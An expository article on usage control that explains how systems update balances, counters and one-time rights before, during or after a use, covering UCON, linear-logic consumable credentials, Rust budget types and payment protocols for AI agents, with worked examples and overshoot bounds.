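# Updating usage counters, balances and one-time rights before, during and after use

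## Attributes that a use changes

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which users and programs may do what to which resources. Most permissions don't change with use, so someone with the right to read a file still has it after reading the file a hundred times. Others are used up. A prepaid phone card loses value with every call, a ticket admits its holder once, and a licence to print a document twice ends after the second copy. To enforce such a limit, a system has to change a stored value because of the use. It can do this before the use starts, during it, or after it ends.

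An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Providers meter and bill language models by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Agents can face limits in tokens, tool calls or US dollars, and *Concordat* (2026), a software package for building agents, keeps a budget in all three. Suppose an agent has a balance of $10 and each call to a paid data service costs $6. The first call fits within the balance, but a second would bring the total to $12.

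A fixed list of permissions cannot express this. If the list has an entry that lets the agent call the data service, the system finds that entry before each call and allows both calls. An administrator could delete the entry after the first call, but that would also block a $3 call the agent could still afford. A price ceiling on each call does not help either, because a ceiling of $6 or more allows both calls and a lower one blocks both. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control for agents, therefore separates a per-action limit, the highest value allowed in one call, from a total limit on the number of calls or the sum of their values, which requires a record of earlier calls.

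Enforcing the limit requires a stored number, a comparison and a subtraction. The balance of $10 covers the first $6 call, so the system allows it and lowers the balance to $4. That does not cover a second $6 call, so the system refuses it, though it would still allow a $3 call.

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, trace the difficulty to the access matrix, the table of users, resources and rights that academic work on access control had centred on for about thirty years. In the matrix, a right exists whether or not anyone is exercising it, and it allows repeated access until someone revokes it. Writing a limit into the policy is not enough unless something also keeps the count. XrML, a rights language for digital content from that period, could express that a student may play a music file five times, but it left the history of plays to the application, so it could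 not express that three plays remain after two. Akaichi and Kirrane (2022), in *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, list the ability to express such changes among the requirements for a usage control language.

### The vocabulary of usage control

Park and Sandhu's model (UCON) extends access control by letting the system repeat its decision during a use and by letting the use change the values on which that decision is based. Researchers still use UCON as a starting point for work on agents. For example, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is presented as an extension of it.

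A subject is whoever or whatever acts, and an object is what the subject acts on. A right is a privilege to use the object in a particular way, such as reading or printing it. An attribute is a property of a subject or an object that the system can consult when it decides whether to allow a use. In the example, the agent is the subject, the data service is the object and calling the service is the right. The $10 is an attribute of the agent. The $6 price is an attribute of the service and the right together, since different rights to one object can have different prices. Park and Sandhu imagine an e-book that costs $10 to read and $15 to read and print.

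An attribute is mutable if the system changes it as a result of use. Park and Sandhu's examples include "$10 worth usage", five uses per day and permission to print twice. UCON determines whether a right exists when a request arrives, rather than looking it up in a stored table. The agent can therefore have the right to a $6 call at noon and lack it a minute later if it has spent too much of its balance in between, even though nobody has revoked the right.

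A sufficient balance does not by itself permit a call. An agent with $10 left may still not be allowed to buy from a particular seller. Park and Sandhu write their rules for admitting a use as necessary conditions, so the balance must cover any call the system allows, but other rules may still forbid a call that the balance covers. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, budgets likewise limit how much otherwise permissible work may run but do not authorize any of it.

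### Who changes a value, how long it lasts and where it sits

*Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* (Park, Zhang and Sandhu, 2004) first sorts attributes by who changes them. Administrator-controlled attributes change only when a person with the authority to change them decides to. That person may be a security officer who gives an employee a new clearance, an employee who switches on one of several job roles for a session, or a parent who limits a child's purchases in an online music store to $20 a month. The paper calls these attributes immutable, which is slightly misleading because people can change them at any time, but the system never changes them on its own. System-controlled attributes are mutable because the system changes them automatically, as when it lowers a credit balance by the price of each use.

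A spending limit normally needs both an attribute that an administrator sets and one that changes with use. The parent sets the $20 limit, and each purchase increases the sum that the child has spent so far this month. Likewise, an operator sets the agent's $10 cap and the system maintains the balance. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, cites a builder of AI apps whose developers doubled the agent's quota of free messages in a single code change. That was an administrative act, whereas the number of free messages a given user has left changes with each message.

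Park and Sandhu point out that any attribute needs a trustworthy source, and that there must also be a trustworthy way to change a mutable attribute. An employee may reasonably switch her own roles on and off, but if an agent could write to its own balance, the balance would not limit its spending.

Park and colleagues then divide mutable attributes by how long they last. A temporary attribute is created when a use starts and disappears when it ends. A persistent attribute outlives the use and affects later decisions. Their example of a prepaid phone card has both. If the card holds $10 and a call costs 50 cents a minute, the system calculates when the call begins that the caller may talk for 20 minutes, and starts counting minutes. The limit and the count are both temporary. If the caller hangs up after 12 minutes, the system deducts $6 and discards both temporary values. The remaining $4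 is persistent and stays on the card for the next call. A temporary attribute need not change during the use. For example, the system can record the start time once and use it to calculate the length of the call.

For an agent, the tokens consumed so far in the current run could be a temporary attribute, and the money left for the month a persistent one. If the system stored the $10 only for the duration of a run, every new run would start with a fresh $10.

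A designer also has to choose which subject or object a value belongs to. Park and Sandhu assume for simplicity that a subject stands for one human being. That assumption is hard to keep for agents, because a single task can involve a user, a coordinating agent, other agents that it delegates work to, and outside services. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats all of these as separate actors with their own identities. A $10 balance attached to one agent limits what that agent spends anywhere. If the balance is attached to the user, it limits what all the agents working for her spend in total. If it is attached to the data service, it limits what all agents together spend there.

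Park and colleagues treat the choice between storing an attribute with the subject or with the object as a matter of design, and for some rules either works. To stop a clerk from issuing a check that she prepared herself, the system can store her name with the check or the check's number with her name. For a usage count, the choice affects what is limited. In Park and Sandhu's example, a count stored with a group of users limits that group, while a count stored with a group of documents limits the use of those documents.

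### Values that fall and values that rise

A consumable attribute decreases with use. As an example, Park and colleagues cite the initial policy of Apple's iTunes music service, which let a user burn the same list of songs to CD ten times. The system stores with each list the number of burns left, allows a burn if that number is at least one, and subtracts one. The idea of consumable rights predates UCON. Park and Sandhu credit 1997 work by Thomas and Sandhu that treated all rights as consumable, each permitting an action once or a fixed number of times. In that work, using up one right could create another for someone else.

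A creditable attribute increases with use and gives the user a new permission once it is high enough. For example, a hospital nurse must observe at least five operations before taking part in one. Each observation adds one to her recorded count, and the system admits her to the operating team once the count reaches five.

A counter of tool calls that rises toward a cap of 100 works like a falling balance, since the cap minus the counter is the number of calls left. It differs from the nurse's record, which also rises with use, in its effect on later permissions. More use leaves the agent with fewer permitted calls, while the nurse gains permitted actions.

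That difference also matters for the timing of the update. Updating early is cautious for a balance, because the money is deducted before anyone can spend it again, but lenient for a record of experience. Park and colleagues raise the nurse's count before the observation begins, so a nurse who leaves after a minute gets the same credit as one who stays to the end.

Consumption also makes uses that look independent depend on each other. *Agenra* describes how a change meant to make permissions more generous can break a task that used to work, when an early call consumes authority that a later call needs. The agent with $10 might spend $6 on a lookup it previously did without, and then be unable to pay $6 for the step that finishes the task, even though the rules allow each call on its own.

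Park and colleagues find that systems change attributes for five purposes. One is to keep balances and records of experience. The others are to keep incompatible actions apart (as with the clerk and her check), to end a use in progress, to record that someone has met a requirement such as accepting a licence, and to restrict a subject further as it reads more sensitive material. They do not claim that the list is complete, and one rule may serve several purposes.

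### Before, during or after the use

Ordinary purchases show how the three update times differ. In a pre-update, for example, a shop deducts the price of an e-book from a reader's prepaid credit before the book opens. In an ongoing update, a system might lower a customer's prepaid credit while she uses internet access charged by the minute, so that she cannot stay online beyond what she has paid for. Park and Sandhu illustrate the post-update with Alice, a member of a digital music library who pays $1 per hour of listening. The library adds her listening time to her account when each piece ends.

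One difference between the cases is that the price of the e-book is known in advance, while Alice's listening time is not. A call to a language model is like Alice's case, because the number of tokens used is known only once the call has finished, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out.

An update has an effect only if some decision takes it into account. UCON allows decisions before and during a use, but not after it, when there is nothing left to permit or stop. A decision may rest on three kinds of test. An authorization tests attributes, for example whether the balance covers the price. An obligation requires someone to do something, such as accept a licence or keep an advertisement open. A condition concerns the surroundings, such as the time of day or the system load. Park and Sandhu combine these tests with the update times as follows, where "no" marks a combination that they consider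 unlikely to be useful in practice or that their definitions rule out.

| Test and time of decision | No update | Update before use | Update during use | Update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Authorization during use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Obligation before use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Obligation during use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condition before use | yes | no | no | no |
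| Condition during use | yes | no | no | no |

The sixteen combinations marked "yes" are the basic UCON models, and real systems will often mix several. None of the sixteen combines conditions with updates, because checking a condition, such as the time of day or the system load, by definition doesn't change any attribute of the subject or the object.

The two other cells marked "no" concern an update during the use when the system decides only beforehand. If the use is a whole run of the agent, the system checks it once, at the start. It then deducts $6 after each call, and the balance goes from $10 to $4 to minus $2. The record is always accurate, but the run continues because the system makes no further decision that could stop it. The deductions can affect only the next request, so a single deduction at the end of the run would work as well. If the system also decides during the run,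 it can end the run when $4 remains and the next call costs $6. If each call counts as a separate use instead, the same deductions are a series of updates before or after single calls, each with its own decision.

The argument holds only if no other use depends on the balance in the meantime. Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, restore the missing combination for generality. They observe that an update during a use cannot affect that use but may affect other uses by the same subject or of the same object. If two runs share the $10, a deduction during the first run can keep the second from starting. The "no" in the table is therefore correct only for a run with its own balance.

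Decisions made during a use can be combined with updates before, during or after it. Park and Sandhu describe an object that ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person arrives, the system lets them in and ends the session that started earliest. To do this, it adds one to the number of users when a session begins and subtracts one when it ends, with no update in between. To remove the person who had been idle longest instead, it would have to keep recording activity throughout each session. A model that makes decisions only during the use admits every request and can stop a use only after it has started. An agent with an empty balance could therefore begin a call, so most systems would also check at the start, as Park and Sandhu expect.

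### What the model leaves open

Park and Sandhu exclude how a system enforces an update, to keep the model separate from the mechanisms that implement it. Their "before" is also approximate. They note that a system may have to carry out a pre-update either ahead of the use, for instance by taking a lock that keeps others out, or immediately after the use begins, as when it deducts electronic cash.

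The agent's rule checks that the balance is at least $6 and then subtracts $6, but it does not require the check and subtraction to be atomic, meaning a single step that no other operation can interrupt. If a second request arrives after the first request's check but before its subtraction, the system still finds $10 and allows both calls.

Zhang and colleagues partly close the gap by restating UCON in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. In their version, the balance must cover the price when the request arrives, and the subtraction must happen between the request and the permission. They decide against checking at the moment of permission, partly because the subtraction has already happened by then. In the $10 example, the balance would be $4, and the check would refuse a call for which the system had just charged the agent. They also assume that every update takes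 effect instantly and, in a footnote, leave delayed and failed updates to standard methods of logging and recovery. Their rules describe one use at a time and do not cover interactions between concurrent uses.

The separation is reasonable for a general model, since one policy may have to run on very different systems. It also means that a system can follow the UCON rule for prepaid credit exactly and still let an agent with $10 spend $12. Some recent work on agents makes the missing assumption explicit. Zhou and Zhang's *Bounded Agents* system tracks an agent's session history and budgets, and they note that its formal guarantee depends on adequate restrictions and on admitting requests one at a time.

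## Charging before the use, and rights that can be used once

If every use has a fixed price, and the system checks the balance and subtracts the price in one atomic step before the use starts, total spending cannot exceed the starting balance. This holds no matter how many uses an agent attempts or how many run at the same time.

To prove this, let B be the starting balance, pᵢ the price of the i-th use the system allows, and bᵢ the balance just after the system charges pᵢ, with b₀ = B.

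1. The system allows the use only if bᵢ₋₁ ≥ pᵢ, and then sets bᵢ = bᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ. The balance therefore never falls below zero.
2. After n uses, the balance is bₙ = B − (p₁ + … + pₙ).
3. Since bₙ ≥ 0, the sum p₁ + … + pₙ is at most B.

For the agent with $10, spending and balance always add up to $10. They are $0 and $10 at the start, and $6 and $4 after the first call.

The proof requires the check and the subtraction to be atomic because both must use the same balance. It requires a fixed price because the system must subtract what the use really costs. If a seller raised the price from $6 to $11 between the check and the subtraction, one call would overdraw the account. Every use must also pass through the check, and nothing else may raise the balance, so the proof does not cover an agent that can pay from a second account or add money to the first.

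On the other hand, the proof holds even if the agent misbehaves or a use doesn't finish. An agent stuck in a loop still runs out of money. If the system crashes after the charge and before the use, the agent loses $6 and gets nothing for it, but it has not spent more than its balance.

### Prepaid credit and counted copies in UCON

Park and Sandhu build the rule for paying per use from a test and an update. Let c be the subject's credit and v the price of exercising the right on the object:

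- Test: the system allows the use only if c ≥ v.
- Pre-update: the system then replaces c with c − v.

Park and colleagues model the iTunes limit on burning CDs the same way, with c as the number of burns left and a price v of one for every burn. The assumption of a fixed price therefore holds automatically, which makes counts the easiest case for a pre-update. The limit applies to the list of songs, not the user, so two people who shared a list would also share its ten burns. A list that differed by one song would be a separate object with its own ten burns.

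Park and Sandhu do not specify exactly when the subtraction happens. It may happen before the use, under a lock, or right after the use has begun. The proof holds in the first case because no other request can read the balance while the lock is in place, even if the number changes a moment late. Without a lock, a second request can arrive after the first use has started but before the subtraction, and find the full $10. If the system crashes, the agent may pay for a use that never starts when the subtraction comes first, or get the use for free when the use comes first. The UCON rule is the same for both, so a policy writer cannot tell from it which error to expect.

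This gap has appeared in payment systems for agents, including x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes how the server answers an unpaid request with its payment terms, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. In one variant, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers together. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduced a failure of this variant in which the server verified a valid voucher and delivered the service, but then could not collect because the claim exceeded the balance. The proposed repair sets the amount aside before delivery, so that no other claim can take it.

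It can also be unclear which event counts as the use. According to *A402* (2026), a proposal for a successor to x402, sellers under x402 do the work before the payment is final and deliver the result afterwards, so the charge comes before the use only if the use is the delivery. The seller risks working unpaid, and the buyer risks paying for a result that never arrives. *SoK* (2026), a study of payment infrastructure for agents, provoked two timing failures in which the service completed the request, but the payment failed and the buyer received no response.

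### The claim that prepaid agents cannot overspend

Some sellers claim that prepayment alone prevents overspending. ATXP, which sells prepaid credit for agents, argues that spending limits configured by a developer depend on code, and code has bugs. Two tool calls may also arrive together and both pass a check on a balance that covers only one of them. ATXP says that with a prepaid balance there is "nothing to enforce", and that an agent cannot overspend for the same reason that a person cannot spend more cash than they have.

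ATXP's own description of its product undermines the comparison with cash. Before each tool call, the system checks the agent's balance. If the balance is sufficient, the call runs and the system deducts its cost. Code enforces this rule, and two simultaneous calls can defeat it, just as ATXP describes for ordinary limits, unless the check and the subtraction are atomic. ATXP does not say that they are. A banknote given to one seller can't also be given to another, but two requests can read the same stored balance. ATXP's sample ledger also contains a subtraction error, deducting 0.05 from 8.3 units and showing 7.3. This is probably a slip in the illustration, but such errors supposedly cannot occur.

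Prepayment changes who bears the loss when the ledger fails. If ATXP cannot collect more than the deposit, the customer owes no more than that, and ATXP or its suppliers pay for the excess. A customer who is invoiced at the end of the month has no such protection. Capping the bill is a real advantage when the worry is money, but it is little help when the limit is meant to control what the agent does, such as stopping it from sending a thousand emails.

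### Premises that a proof uses up

The rules so far leave the right in place and lower a number stored with it. A stronger kind of rule removes the right itself after one use. *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) developed this idea for credentials, which are digitally signed statements such as "Alice lets Bob open her office door".

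In some access-control systems, a person requesting access combines credentials into a formal proof that the policy permits the request. A program called a reference monitor guards the resource and grants access after checking the proof. A signed statement stays valid however often it is copied, so a client could pay a computing service once and use the same proof of payment to run several jobs.

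Bowers and colleagues use linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, a premise can be used repeatedly. From "I have $6" and "$6 buys a lookup", I can conclude that I have a lookup, and since "I have $6" remains true, I can draw the same conclusion again. In linear logic, the first inference uses up the $6. Their logic builds on the one in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, which Garg, Bauer and colleagues designed to model consumable authorizations.

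A statement in this logic has the form Γ; Δ ⊢ F. It means that one can obtain a single copy of F by using every item in Δ exactly once and the items in Γ any number of times. Reusable credentials go into Γ and consumable ones into Δ. Two rules do most of the work:

- The hypothesis rule gives Γ; F ⊢ F. If Δ contains F and nothing else, one can conclude F.
- The copy rule lets a proof take as many copies as it needs of anything in Γ.

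Bowers and colleagues apply the logic to an office door. Alice is out of town, and her student Bob needs a book from her office, so she wants to let him open the door once. Write *ask* for Bob's signed request, *open* for Alice's permission to open the door, and *ask* ⊸ *open* for her delegation, which turns one request into one permission. The request is reusable and the delegation is consumable. Leaving out the parts of the original proof that track who asserts each statement, the argument runs as follows, with a dot for an empty Δ:

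1. *ask*; *ask* ⊢ *ask*, by the hypothesis rule.
2. *ask*; · ⊢ *ask*, by the copy rule, since the request is in Γ.
3. *ask*; *open* ⊢ *open*, by the hypothesis rule.
4. *ask*; *ask* ⊸ *open* ⊢ *open*, by applying the delegation to lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 is the proof Bob needs. To prove that he may open the door twice, he would have to apply the delegation twice, but Δ contains it only once. If Alice had issued it as a reusable credential, it would be in Γ and he could copy it for every visit.

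The same approach can express limits that involve no counting. For example, an adviser who reads one company's files may have to lose access to a competitor's. A system can enforce this by consuming the adviser's credential for the competitor's files when the adviser reads the first company's files.

### Who records that a credential is spent

The logic stops Bob from using the delegation twice in one proof, but he can still attach the same file to a later proof. The running system therefore has to record that he has used it, and Bowers and colleagues had to decide when a credential counts as used.

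The design consumes a credential after the proof is complete and before the reference monitor checks it, which gives "before the use" a more exact meaning than it has in UCON. If the monitor consumed credentials when it checked a proof, the same proof would be valid at one moment and invalid at the next, and nobody could tell which by examining it. If software consumed credentials while it searched for a proof, it would waste most of them on dead ends.

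Each consumable credential names a ratifier, a server that keeps track of its uses. When Bob arrives at the office, the following happens:

1. The computer at the door sends his phone a challenge that contains a fresh number.
2. The phone builds the proof and sends it to the ratifier that Alice's credential names.
3. The ratifier confirms that the delegation is unused, records the use, and signs an approval that covers only this credential, this proof and this challenge.
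4. The door computer checks the proof and the approval, and opens the door.

If Bob tries again, the ratifier finds the recorded use and refuses. He also can't reuse his old approval, because the door now sends a different number. For a credential that permits ten uses, the ratifier would refuse the eleventh.

The credential is used up in the logic, but it remains on Bob's phone. In the running system, a server compares a count with a limit and then changes the count. These two steps must be atomic for the guarantee to hold, as with a prepaid balance. In another of the paper's examples, Alice buys goods for $100. Her bank's ratifier deducts the $100 when it approves her proof, and the shop owner releases the goods after checking the proof. These are the steps of UCON's prepaid rule, except that the shop owner also receives signed evidence that he can present to his own bank. The bank records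 the number in the proof so that he cannot cash it twice.

The problem is harder when different parties control the credentials in one proof. Someone buying a cinema ticket needs both money, which her bank tracks, and a seat, which the cinema tracks. If the bank records its part first and the cinema turns out to be full, she has paid but has no seat. Bowers and colleagues therefore require that either all the ratifiers (here, the bank and the cinema) record the use or none do.

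They achieve this with a contract-signing protocol, which ends with either every honest party holding a contract signed by all or nobody holding one. The signatures are the ratifiers' approvals. Each ratifier takes part only if its credential is still unused, and records a use only if the protocol succeeds. In their largest example, a student registering for a class that meets three times a week needs three free hours in her timetable, a seat in the class and four remaining credit hours. These are five consumable credentials under three ratifiers, and she should lose either all of them or none.

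Such protocols usually need a trusted third party that can settle disputes by completing a promised signature or cancelling the attempt. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving this role to the person who requests access, who could cheat to gain unlimited use. In the protocol they implemented, the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, though they expected a typical proof to need no more than two consumable credentials. *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, by Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, describes a later design in which the file system consults a database of use-once certificates during file access. The experiments showed no significant overhead in practice.

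### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A ratifier guards against people who copy credentials. Inside a single program, the more likely problem is a programmer's mistake, such as giving the same budget to two sub-agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) addresses this with the type system of the programming language Rust. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, uses a value's type to determine what the code may do with that value. If the type is affine, the code may use the value at most once.

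Suppose the variable *b* holds a budget of $10. Spending $6 consumes *b* and returns a new budget of $4 under another name. If a later line uses *b*, the program won't compile. The other operations work the same way.

| Operation | What the program gets | What the compiler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Spend part of a budget | A new budget with the remainder | Any later use of the old budget |
| Split a budget | Two budgets that add up to the old one | Any later use of the old budget |
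| Merge two budgets | One budget with their sum | Any later use of either |
| Copy a budget | Nothing, as the type offers no copying | The attempt to copy |

A coordinating agent with $10 can split off $3 for a sub-agent, continue with $7, and merge in whatever the sub-agent returns, but it cannot also keep the original $10. Khan wrote nine small programs that break the rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine.

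Affine types, unlike linear logic, let a program discard a value without using it. Khan chose affine types so that an agent that stops because of an error can drop the rest of its budget without extra code. Bowers and colleagues chose linear logic to prevent credentials from silently disappearing. Both choices fit their purpose, because dropping part of a budget can only reduce spending and so keeps it under the cap, while losing a credential such as a concert ticket harms its holder.

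The compiler does not limit what anything costs. It never sees a price, and the program compares the budget with the estimated charge only as it runs. Khan states the resulting guarantee as two inequalities:

actual charges ≤ amounts subtracted in advance ≤ starting budget

The second inequality is the proof for prepaid balances, and the types ensure that the balance cannot be duplicated. The first inequality needs outside assumptions: the estimate must be high enough, the provider must keep to its published prices and the length limit on the model's output, and it must report usage truthfully if the program returns unspent amounts. Khan excludes reasoning models because providers bill for hidden tokens that the length limit does not cover.

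Khan's approach has other gaps. Any code allowed to create budgets can create a new one from nothing, so Khan restricts that operation to an approved list of files. The protection also ends at the boundary of the program, so agents that share a budget across several servers need a common record. Khan's argument covers the source code and does not prove that the compiled program preserves the source code's properties. None of the 21 agent projects Khan surveyed is written in Rust. Most agent software is in Python, which has no affine types, so Khan's Python version can only mark a budget as used at run time.

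For a single agent, the types made no measurable difference. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates stayed under the cap in all 30 runs, as the Rust version did. The types matter when sub-agents share a budget, because they reject code that would let the sub-agents race each other. This makes a correct limit harder to break by accident, but no stricter.

### Paying for uses that fail

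The main objection to charging first is that the user pays for failures. If the agent's $6 call returns an error, the agent has $4 left and no result. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* reproduced this with MPP, another payment protocol for agents, in a case where the server accepted the payment and then reported that the service was unavailable. In tests of x402, *SoK* found that payment up front prevented unpaid work but could leave the buyer charged without receiving the service. The retry it tested did not restore the service.

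The usual remedy is a refund. If the system keeps the balance itself, it can refund the charge by adding $6 back, and the proof still works for the charges that remain. But the refund has to be for a use that did not happen. If the service did the work and only its answer was lost, the refund lets the agent buy another $6 of service with the same money. After a crash, it may be hard to know whether the service did the work.

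Refunds are harder when the money has already gone to an outside seller. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* points out that under the x402 scheme for fixed prices, nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through. None of the three x402 schemes includes a hold on the money that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, and any refund is a separate payment.

Other remedies avoid refunds. For MPP, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* proposes that the server record a claim for the buyer as soon as it accepts the payment. The buyer can then get delivery or compensation later without paying again. The buyer is still charged before use and depends on the server to honour the claim. *A402* proposes making a payment final only if the seller has carried out the request correctly and delivered the result. This would remove the buyer's risk of paying for nothing, but it relies on a protected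 area of the processor to enforce the exchange.

Bowers and colleagues compare a valid proof that fails to bring access to a ticket for a rained-out baseball game. The holder should get her money back, but the logic cannot arrange a refund, so another procedure must handle it. To make such cases rarer, they suggest that the policy can require a promise from the resource's own monitor that a valid proof will bring access. This promise can itself be a consumable credential. If the cinema cannot promise a seat, the ratifiers record nothing and the buyer keeps her money. If it breaks its promise, she can show the approved proof to an arbiter.

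Even a reliable refund takes time. While the system holds $6 for a call that will eventually fail, the agent has only $4 available, so the system refuses another $6 call that would have fitted under the cap. This matters little if the system holds the money for less than a second, but more if it holds it for an hour.

Refunding a one-time right means restoring it, and doing so by mistake can cause more harm than not restoring it. Suppose a person approves a single bank transfer and the connection breaks during the transfer. If the system restores the approval although the money was sent, the agent may send it again, whereas if the system wrongly withholds the approval, someone has to confirm what happened and approve the transfer again. For actions that are hard to undo, it is usually better to leave the right spent until someone has checked whether the action went through.

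The other objection is that the price may be unknown when the use starts, which leaves a pre-update with no amount to subtract. The amount is known in advance for a CD burn, an approval or a data service with a fixed fee, but not for a phone call of uncertain length or for most calls to a language model. A system can still charge first if it sets aside the most that the use could cost and returns the difference. Otherwise it has to subtract the cost during or after the use.

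## Charging during or after the use

Nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until it ends. Suppose the agent with $10 makes calls that usually cost five cents but can cost up to $4. If the system deducts $4 before each call and refunds nothing, it rejects the third call after the agent has used about ten cents' worth of service. If it deducts five cents instead, it undercharges for every expensive call. A system that charges after each call avoids both problems because it can deduct the actual cost.

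Because the system charges after the call, a wrong price estimate can't block a call that would have fitted under the cap. A call that fails before the provider does any work costs nothing, so no refund is needed. The system checks recorded spending against the cap before each call and records the cost once the agent has its answer. It doesn't need to lock the balance, so a hundred calls can start at the same moment without queuing.

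The drawback is that the system may not detect that the agent has crossed the cap until the money has been spent. How much the agent can overspend depends mainly on whether the system counts during the use or only at the end.

### A bill that grows after each use

Park and Sandhu give a simple post-update rule for members who pay by the minute. Let e be the member's recorded expense, v the price per minute and t the length of the use in minutes:

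- Test: the system allows the use only if the person is a member.
- Post-update: when the use ends, the system replaces e with e + v × t.

At the music library's price of $1 an hour, a member who listens to a 45-minute symphony adds 75 cents to her expense. The test does not use her expense, so the rule bills her without limiting how much she can owe. If she left music playing for a 30-day month, she would owe $720, and the system would have allowed every request. The core model does not cover collecting the money. Park and Sandhu treat a monthly payment as a "global obligation", a duty that can affect only future requests, so the expense does not affect the library's decisions until the payment is due.

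The library can also use the bill as a limit, by letting a member start a new piece only while her recorded expense is below $10. A member with $9.50 on record can still start a four-hour opera, which brings her to $13.50. The library refuses her next request, but it allowed the opera because its record covered only the pieces that had already ended.

The same problem appears in another version of the rule for an object that ten people may use at once. To make room for an eleventh, the system ends the session of the user with the longest total usage time, which it updates at the end of each session. Zhang and colleagues note that this total leaves out the session in progress. The system can therefore disconnect a user who has two hours on record and connected a minute ago, rather than one who has one hour on record and has been connected for nine hours.

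A system may charge after use even when the price is known beforehand. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a reader may open any book assigned to her reading group, and the system adds the book's fixed cost to her expense after she has finished. Because the cost doesn't depend on her use, the system could also charge her before she opens the book. Charging later gives her credit, which is a business decision.

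### A phone call that the system can cut off

A prepaid phone card needs a real limit, since its issuer may have no way to collect from a caller who talks past the balance. Let b be the balance on the card, v the price per minute, and a and u the temporary values for minutes allowed and minutes used. The rule that Park and colleagues give works as follows:

1. The system connects the call only if b ≥ v, so the card must cover at least one minute.
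2. Before the call starts, the system sets a = b / v.
3. During the call, it keeps adding one to u as the minutes pass.
4. It stops the call if u > a.
5. After the call, it replaces b with b − u × v.

With $10 on the card and a price of $0.10 a minute, a is 100. If the caller never hangs up, the last minutes look like this:

| Minutes counted | Is the count above 100? | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
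| 99 | No, the call continues | $9.90 |
| 100 | No, the call continues | $10.00 |
| 101 | Yes, the system stops the call | $10.10 |

The rule as printed therefore deducts $10.10 from a card that held $10, leaving a balance of minus ten cents. The rule's definitions don't allow this, because they require the balance to be a natural number.

The comparison causes the error. If the system stops the call when u ≥ a, the call ends at 100 minutes and the card's balance is zero. This fix works if the system counts each minute when it ends. If the system counts each minute when it begins, it cuts the caller off at the start of the hundredth minute and still charges for that minute.

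Another error occurs when the price doesn't divide the balance evenly. At 30 cents a minute, $10 pays for 33⅓ minutes. Because the count goes from 33 to 34, even the repaired comparison doesn't stop the call until 34 minutes, when it has cost $10.20. The system also has to round the allowance down to 33 minutes, so that the call ends at $9.90.

Ten or twenty cents matter little on a phone card. But if a rule meant to allow an agent one bank transfer refused further transfers only when the count was *above* one, the agent could make two.

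The balance on the card stays at $10 throughout the call. The system enforces the limit by checking the temporary count rather than the balance, so a second call started on the same card during the first would also begin with 100 minutes. The system can also stop a single call at the same point by lowering the credit itself during use, as with prepaid internet access.

### The states of a use

In their temporal logic version of UCON, Zhang and colleagues describe a use as a series of states. The subject can request and end a use. The system can permit, deny or revoke it, and carries out all the updates.

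| State | What it means | What can happen next | Possible updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The subject has not made a request | The subject makes one | None |
| Requesting | The request awaits a decision | The system permits or denies it | Pre-update |
| Denied | The system has refused the request | The use is over | Pre-update |
| Accessing | The use is in progress | The subject ends it or the system revokes it | Ongoing updates |
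| Revoked | The system has stopped the use | The use is over | Post-update |
| End | The subject has finished | The use is over | Post-update |

Despite its name, a pre-update can also follow a denial. A system could use one to count refused requests, for example.

An ongoing update can take place at least once during the use, in every state while the use is in progress, or whenever some condition holds. A rule that measures idle time uses the last form, since the count should rise only while the user is idle. The "at least once" form is too weak for a spending limit, because a single update just before the end would satisfy it, and the money would already be spent by then. The phone card therefore needs an update in every state.

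Post-updates have two formulas, one for each way in which a use can end:

- *endaccess* → ◇ *postupdate*
- *revokeaccess* → ◇ *postupdate*

The arrow means "implies" and the diamond means "eventually". Under the first formula, a post-update must eventually follow if the subject ends the use. The second formula requires the same if the system stops the use. If the system decides only before the use, the first formula is enough, because that model has no forced stops. A system that can stop a use needs both. If a policy contained only the first formula and the system stopped an agent that had spent $9 of its $10, the policy would not require any charge, and the agent could start again with $10 on record.

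The update after an ordinary end can differ from the update after a forced stop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary end could add to the subject's total usage time, while a forced stop could record when and why it happened, for auditing. For a spending limit, the system has to deduct the cost in both cases.

"Eventually" sets no deadline in seconds or minutes, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the formulas for one use cover only the period up to the same subject's next request for the same object. A call to a data service must therefore be charged by the time the agent next requests that service, but not necessarily before the agent calls a different service, even if the agent pays for both from the same $10.

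The formula for a forced stop is much stricter. If the test fails at any moment during the use, the system must revoke the use at once. Park and Sandhu expect real systems to repeat the test at set times or after certain events. An agent can keep spending between tests, and may also do so while the system shuts it down.

### The most an ongoing update can miss

These delays put an upper bound on the overshoot. Let R be the highest rate at which the use can spend money, T the longest time between two tests, and D the longest time it takes to stop the use after a failed test.

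1. At the last test that the use passed, its spending was no higher than the cap.
2. The next test came at most T later and failed. In that time the use spent at most R × T.
3. The stop took effect at most D after that, and in the meantime the use spent at most R × D.

overshoot ≤ R × (T + D)

For the phone card, R is $0.10 a minute. If the system tests once a minute and cuts the line instantly, the bound is $0.10, which equals the overspend under the printed rule.

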